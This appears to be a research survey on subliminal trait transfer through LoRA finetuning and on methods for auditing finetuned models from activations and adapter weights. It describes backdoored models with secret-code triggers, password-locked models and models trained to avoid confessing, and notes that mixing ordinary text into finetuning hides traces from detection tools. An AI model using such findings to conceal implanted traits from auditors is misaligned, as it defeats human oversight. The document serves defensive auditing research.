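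In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students based on Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba model that also handles images, learned from 100,000 number sequences. The log-probability of trait-related answers rose by 3.87 at rank 8 and by 3.42 at rank 256, showing little of the decline that Nief and colleagues had seen. Students that learned a preference for cats through full finetuning still generated cats more often than the original model.

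*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed reply. They found that the best learning rate depends on the rank. When they tuned it separately for each rank, the inverted U disappeared, and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256 for all four animals they tried. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully finetuned student. They chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, excluding students that had stopped writing coherent text, so these figures show how much can transfer rather than how much typically does.

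Feng and colleagues also produced the effect without lowering the rank. Students with rank-256 adapters barely acquired the trait from 10,000 sequences. With a penalty that shrinks the adapter's weights after each step, they acquired it about as strongly as rank-8 students, or more strongly. Training on more distinct sequences also helped, but repeating a small set for longer didn't have the same effect. Full finetuning needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 adapter before the trait appeared. Feng and colleagues attribute these results to regularisation, meaning anything that keeps the update from fitting each training example in detail, including LoRA.

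The student's capacity to memorise may explain this. A student with enough capacity can lower its loss by memorising individual number sequences, which doesn't change its preference among animals. If it can't memorise them, because its adapter is small, its weights are penalised or there are too many sequences, it can lower its loss more through a shift that makes all the sequences slightly more likely. The teacher's preference for cats slightly biased every sequence, so a shift that fits this bias also makes the student prefer cats. This suggests that a large, varied set of documents with a consistent slant may be more likely to teach a stance than a small set that the model can memorise.

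Feng and colleagues found milder versions of the pattern in data closer to ordinary finetuning. In one setting, a teacher model with a preference, such as favouring the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions, and a filter removed every answer that seemed to reveal the preference. LoRA passed on the preference more strongly than full finetuning at every rank, although the difference between low and high ranks was small for some targets. Other researchers have since found subtle traces of the preference in such filtered answers, so they may not be as free of meaning as the number sequences.

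Based on preliminary experiments, they also suspect that the best amount of regularisation depends on how complex the trait is. A liking for cats may need only one direction, whereas a more elaborate disposition could need more than the one a rank-1 adapter provides. This is consistent with the word game in Bozoukov and colleagues' experiments, where the smallest adapters lagged behind.

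## Reading an adapter: what activations and weights reveal

If a learned stance is often a single direction in the activations, someone with the finetuned model but not its training data could look for that direction and describe it in words. Linear probes, which researchers used on implanted facts, can't do this because they only test statements the researcher already has.

A reading can be more or less detailed. If a model was trained on documents in which professional bakers set their ovens to 450°F, a coarse reading gives the topic, baking. A finer one gives the temperature claim, and a very fine one would give a detail from only a few documents, such as the name of a baker they quote.

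### Subtracting the base model

The Activation Difference Lens, which Julian Minder and colleagues present in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, starts from text that has nothing to do with the finetuning. The team runs the base model and the finetuned model on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text. At each of the first five token positions, they compare the residual streams halfway up the two models and average the difference:

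δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

Here h′ⱼ is the finetuned model's vector at position j and hⱼ is the base model's. They interpret δⱼ in three ways. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the vector to list the words it makes more likely. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt in which each word is repeated after an arrow, so the model continues the pattern by naming a word close to the vector. Steering adds a multiple of the vector at every position while the finetuned model answers an ordinary request.

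In a Qwen model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences, Patchscope assigned 95% probability to an arrow like those in its prompt, but "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten most likely tokens. When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the joke involved a "cozy cat coffee". For a small Gemma model trained on the false baking documents, the most likely token was "Culinary", and the Korean words for art and science were near the top.

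Minder and colleagues tested 33 finetuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had been finetuned on documents containing implanted claims, and the others had been trained to give harmful advice, play a word-guessing game or express a love of cats. The lens compares only activations, so it applies to both LoRA and full finetuning.

To measure how much the lens reveals, the researchers asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained on. In some runs GPT-5 saw the lens results, and in others only the models' ordinary answers. It could also send a limited number of prompts to the base and finetuned models. A second language model graded GPT-5's description of the training from 1 to 5. For the document-trained models, naming the core topic earned a 2, and higher grades required specific claims.

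| What GPT-5 had | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the lens, GPT-5 therefore identified the broad objective more than twice as often and the specifics about 30 times as often. The second ratio is large mainly because the baseline is 1%. Even with the lens, GPT-5 missed most of the specifics for seven models in ten. For the small Gemma model, it described technical cooking instruction with a scientific vocabulary, which scored 3.

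The single-layer formula may explain why the topic is easier to read than the claim. Averaging over thousands of unrelated passages removes most input-specific effects and leaves the constant shift, which should reflect what all the documents have in common. If so, a claim that every document repeats may show up faintly, and a name from one document hardly at all. Steering can add some detail because it pushes the finetuned model onto the topic, and the model then generates text from what it learned about it.

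### Overfitting to one theme

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting to the theme that all the documents share, much like the habit of mentioning Relyvrio where it didn't belong. They tested this by replacing only the part of the finetuned activations that lies along δⱼ with the base model's value:

h̃ = Ph + (I − P)h′

P is the projection onto δⱼ. The replacement raised the loss on the finetuning documents in all three models tested, so the shift was helping on those documents. In a Qwen and a Llama model it also lowered the loss on ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift is a bias that harms the model elsewhere. It didn't in a Gemma model, but almost any replacement of this kind did some harm in that model.

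Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning set removed most of the trace. Each mixed set contained 40,000 documents about the claim and up to 80,000 unrelated texts. Adding 4,000 unrelated texts made the trace much weaker, and with 40,000 unrelated texts, GPT-5's average grade was at most 2 for every model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the trace vanished with 4,000, but the model also believed the false claims less. Belief fell much less in the other two models.

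A model can hold a claim without a readable trace, so finding nothing with the lens is weak evidence that nobody has implanted anything. Slocum and colleagues' standard recipe already includes this much ordinary text, so the lens may well fail to detect models made that way.

The result also affects what researchers can conclude from narrowly trained models. Safety teams build such models to test their auditing tools, and a tool that succeeds on them may be detecting the uniformity of the training data. In the same analysis, ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace, and finetuning on a broad professional domain left a weaker trace than narrow training did. Many of the stance experiments also used data with a single theme, so their finding that an adapter works much like one steering vector may apply more to narrow training than to finetuning in general.

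### Models that read activations

Language models can also learn to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model to accept activation vectors alongside text, so a user can supply a vector and ask what it represents. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the oracle as a LoRA-finetuned copy of the model under study, with the vectors placed at reserved positions in its prompt. The tests include finetuned models, whose activations contain information that isn't in the prompt, although the oracle wasn't trained on activations from finetuned models.

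An oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes between a concept's presence in a vector and the oracle's ability to put it into words, and studies oracles that develop blind spots for particular concepts. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) worked on oracles that read several layers at once and on estimating an oracle's uncertainty by sampling repeated answers.

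A more basic difficulty with unknown facts is that a vector contains a fact only if the prompt made the model retrieve it. An auditor who has never heard of the ice cream carts has no reason to collect activations from a sentence about them.

Researchers also use crosscoders to look for features that only the finetuned model uses. A crosscoder learns one large dictionary of features for two models, with only a few features active at a time. Researchers have applied crosscoders to chat training and to planted backdoors. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) more directly examines a rank-1 adapter trained for reasoning. At each matrix it modifies, the adapter reduces the input to a single number, so one can list the tokens where that number is large. One of these numbers is consistently large on the word "Wait", and another on single-letter variables in mathematics. These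 examples are hand-picked and concern reasoning habits. No comparable analysis of individual finetuned facts seems to exist.

### Teaching a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train an adapter that makes a finetuned model describe what finetuning did to it. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They begin with the answer, for example "Harry Potter", and then finetune a copy of the base model so that the answer is true of it. After repeating this thousands of times, they have models M₁ to Mₙ with known answers y₁ to yₙ, and they train one new adapter D to minimise

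(1/n) Σ loss(Mᵢ + D, q → yᵢ)

Here q is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and Mᵢ + D is the i-th finetuned model with D attached. The finetuned weights stay frozen, so D can lower the loss only by learning to extract a description from the changes each finetuning made. The test is whether D also works on finetuned models that were not used to train it.

In the first experiment, each model had a rank-1 adapter that made it bring up a hidden topic, such as basketball, but only if the user's message began with a secret code. The team trained a rank-16 adapter D on 4,660 of these models and tested it on 100 others. On Qwen3-4B, its answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, while the answers the finetuned models gave when asked directly scored 1.21. Adapter D's score was still 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code. Adapter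 D, trained only on rank-1 changes, also worked on higher ranks and on fully finetuned models, though it worked less well on fully finetuned Qwen3-4B models.

The second experiment comes closer to learning from documents. For each of 8,860 invented headlines, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, GPT-4o mini wrote 100 stories that never state the headline in one sentence. A rank-8 adapter learned to produce these stories in reply to a fixed request, and D had to recover the headline. D did better than the simpler method of asking the finetuned model for a story and having another model summarise it.

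An adapter D trained for one of these tasks was useless for the other:

| Model | Training of D | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Gemma3-4B | Hidden topics | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Gemma3-4B | Headlines | 1.16 | 4.56 |

In training, each D answered only one question, about one kind of finetuning, so it may have learned to look for one kind of change. Goel and colleagues think that larger and more varied training sets could help. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a single adapter on models with many kinds of known behaviour, including models that answer mathematics questions correctly only when given a password.

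D also failed on the secret codes. When the team trained it to report the code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 right on any of five models. The team compares this to a program that answers "yes" to one scrambled password. Anyone who reads the program can see that it sometimes says "yes", but working out the password is much harder.

In the key-value picture, the code belongs to the key side of the adapter and the topic to the value side. Any push along the output direction is enough to bring up the topic, but finding the code requires searching for an input that the adapter would respond to. A trained fact has both a key and a value, so recovering only the value would reveal that "Lila Sorvino" has become a more likely name, but not that she owns ice cream carts.

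The main experiment recovered whole events, but each adapter had learned only one event, from 100 stories, and the same fixed request brought it up every time. This shows that a model can describe the one thing its adapter was trained on, but the experiment didn't test whether a model can pick out one fact among thousands. The method also runs the finetuned model, so D may be using activations as much as weights, a question Goel and colleagues leave open.

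### One adapter, many pairs of matrices

Reading the weights without running the model raises a problem of its own, because the numbers in an adapter file aren't unique. Take a rank-2 adapter with columns b₁ and b₂ in B and rows a₁ and a₂ in A. Its correction can be written in two ways:

BA = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ = (b₁ + b₂)a₁ + b₂(a₂ − a₁)

Both versions change the model in exactly the same way, but one has the column b₁ and the other b₁ + b₂. In general, for any invertible r × r matrix G,

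BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

A rank-16 adapter can be split into sixteen rules in infinitely many ways, which limits how literally we can read it as sixteen rules. The rule is fixed only at rank 1, apart from its scale and sign. Two adapters that make the same change to the model can therefore be stored as different numbers, and a program that learns from those numbers may treat the adapters as unrelated.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove the ambiguity by describing the product BA instead of its factors. They use the singular value decomposition, the same ordered sum of rank-one terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ that Dennis and colleagues used to measure effective rank. It depends only on BA and is unique except for signs and ties between equal σᵢ. There is no need to build the full matrix:

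1. Write B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ have length one and are at right angles to each other, and R₁ and R₂ are small r × r matrices.
2. Then BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ, so all the information about the σᵢ is in the small matrix R₁R₂ᵀ.
3. Decompose that small matrix and multiply its directions by Q₁ and Q₂.

This took 0.8 milliseconds per matrix instead of 73. Han and colleagues then trained a transformer on the resulting directions and strengths to predict what data each adapter had learned from. They used image-generator adapters trained on photographs of faces or birds with certain features, and Llama-3.2-3B adapters trained on texts that express certain emotions. The table shows how often the transformer ranks an adapter with a given attribute above one without it, where 50% is chance.

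| Attribute of the training data | Canonical form | Best program using raw A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Facial features | 89.6% | 60.7% |
| Bird features | 73.7% | 50.4% |
| Emotions in text | 61.3% | 51.8% |

An earlier method, which instead builds the ambiguity into the program's design, did about as well on faces but not on emotions. Performance was easier to predict than content. The program estimated the accuracy of adapters trained on a school science test from their weights alone, to within 0.32 points on average. Those adapters were all trained on the same task with different settings, so the program may mostly have learned to tell good settings from bad ones.

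The emotion result comes closest to reading text, but it is the weakest result. An emotion is also far less specific than a fact.

A canonical form makes two copies of the same adapter look the same, but its terms needn't correspond to separate facts. Suppose a layer stores two associations of equal strength, d₁k₁ᵀ + d₂k₂ᵀ, where the outputs d₁ and d₂ are at right angles and the keys k₁ and k₂ have a cosine of 0.3. The singular value decomposition gives one term pairing d₁ + d₂ with k₁ + k₂ and another pairing d₁ − d₂ with k₁ − k₂, so each term mixes the two facts equally. With thousands of overlapping keys, there is no reason to expect any term to represent one fact.

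The input directions vᵢ carry some information about what activates the adapter. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) points out that, in image generators, an adapter doesn't respond to an input orthogonal to all of these directions. In a language model, though, they are directions in the space of internal activations, so one still has to find text that produces activations along them.

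### From weights to words

Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, tried to recover an entire document from an adapter. Their documents are skills, instructions of a few hundred to a few thousand words that tell a model how to handle a kind of task. For the main comparison they used rank-8 adapters for Qwen3-8B from a hypernetwork, a network that converts a document directly into adapter weights without ordinary finetuning.

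The team could identify an adapter's skill very well from its weights. Adapters for different skills were mostly alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88, so the team subtracted the part they shared and projected the remaining output directions onto the model's output vocabulary. Of an adapter's top 40 words, 73% occurred in its own document and 11% in other documents. A trained program matched all 37 test adapters to the right document among 237 candidates. But an auditor with only one adapter can't compute the shared part, and without the subtraction only 40% of the top words matched the adapter's document.

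Reconstructing the instructions was much harder. The table shows the share of a document's key instructions that each method recovered, as judged by a language model. The last column shows results with the adapter of a different skill.

| Method | Runs the adapter | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords and similar instructions found from the weights | No | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Learned encoding of all the weights | No | 22.7% | 22.5% |
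| Executing Writer, adapter only | Yes | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| Executing Writer, adapter and keywords | Yes | 43.7% | 1.3% |

The wrong-adapter column shows that the second method wrote plausible documents that did not depend on the adapter. The team estimates that its learned encoding passed on about one bit per thousand tokens. The first method did depend on the weights, but it drew on a bank of about 209,000 instructions from other documents, so it was closer to searching that bank than to reading the adapter. The Executing Writer, a small extra adapter trained to make the adapted model write out its document, recovered much more. A second judge scored every method 7 to 21 points higher but also ranked the Executing Writer first.

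Recovery depended even more on how the adapter had learned its document. The Executing Writer recovered about 92% of the instructions from rank-64 adapters trained with ordinary gradient steps to recite a document. It recovered 1 to 2% from adapters trained only on answers that a document had shaped. Document finetuning, like recitation, trains the model to produce the text itself, but it spreads a claim over thousands of different texts, a case the experiments don't cover.

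A smaller test compares what weights and activations reveal. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with rank-16 LoRA to play a text-based household game, and gave one version an arbitrary habit of typing "inventory" just before the winning move. When they converted the directions of the weight update into words, "inventory" ranked first both for this adapter and for one without the habit. They also examined the difference in activations during play, after subtracting the average over three adapters. At layer 26, "inventory" ranked first for the adapter with the habit and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. They chose the layer after seeing the results, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. A plausible explanation is that the weights show everything the adapter can add to the model's activations, while the activations show what it adds in a given situation.

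### Reading a single unknown fact

In *LoRAcles* (2026), Celeste De Schamphelaere and colleagues train many LoRA adapters on small sets of pretraining documents, then train a language model to answer questions about those documents from the adapter weights alone. Their largest training set had 100,000 adapters. According to its documentation, *LoRAcle*, a version for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B, compresses a weight change into a series of vectors and adds them to the residual stream of the model that answers the questions, without running the finetuned model.

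De Schamphelaere and colleagues report the best results so far on AuditBench, and some success at describing triggers that depend on the meaning of a prompt. The forum post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* describes AuditBench as 56 LoRA-finetuned models that were also trained to avoid confessing. Published figures for individual readers need careful interpretation. The documentation of *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b* gives a peak success rate of 48.2%, but this counts a model as solved if any of six answers matches. It also states that loosely worded reference descriptions raise scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

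In *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, the developer ceselder tested a similar reader on 150 unseen finetunes. The loss on the correct answers was 1.93 per token with the right weights and 2.47 with another finetune's weights. The difference of 0.54 corresponds to about 0.8 bits per token, hundreds of times more than Swadha and colleagues got through their learned encoding, so their one bit is not an upper limit on what weights can reveal. However, the two tasks differ, and part of the gap may come from the wrong weights misleading the reader.

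At 0.8 bits per token, a hundred-token answer carries 80 bits, in principle enough to specify a random ten-digit number, which takes 33. In practice, most of the information seems to be about the topic. For a model trained on texts about stone-crushing machinery, the reader's answer included granite, aggregate production and types of crusher. According to the documentation, "specific named entities can drift". *LoRAcles* reports that its readers hallucinate and find only the most prominent changes in behaviour.

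No published work up to November 2026 appears to show anyone reading a single unknown fact from adapter weights alone. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) credits *Weight Oracles* (2026) with up to 99% accuracy, but on the task of simulating very small transformers with the help of external code. A fact in a large model's adapter is one small change among many, and its key has meaning only inside the frozen network. An auditor who learns from the weights that a model was finetuned on documents about ice cream carts can still ask the model who runs them, which is enough if the model recalls the fact when asked directly.
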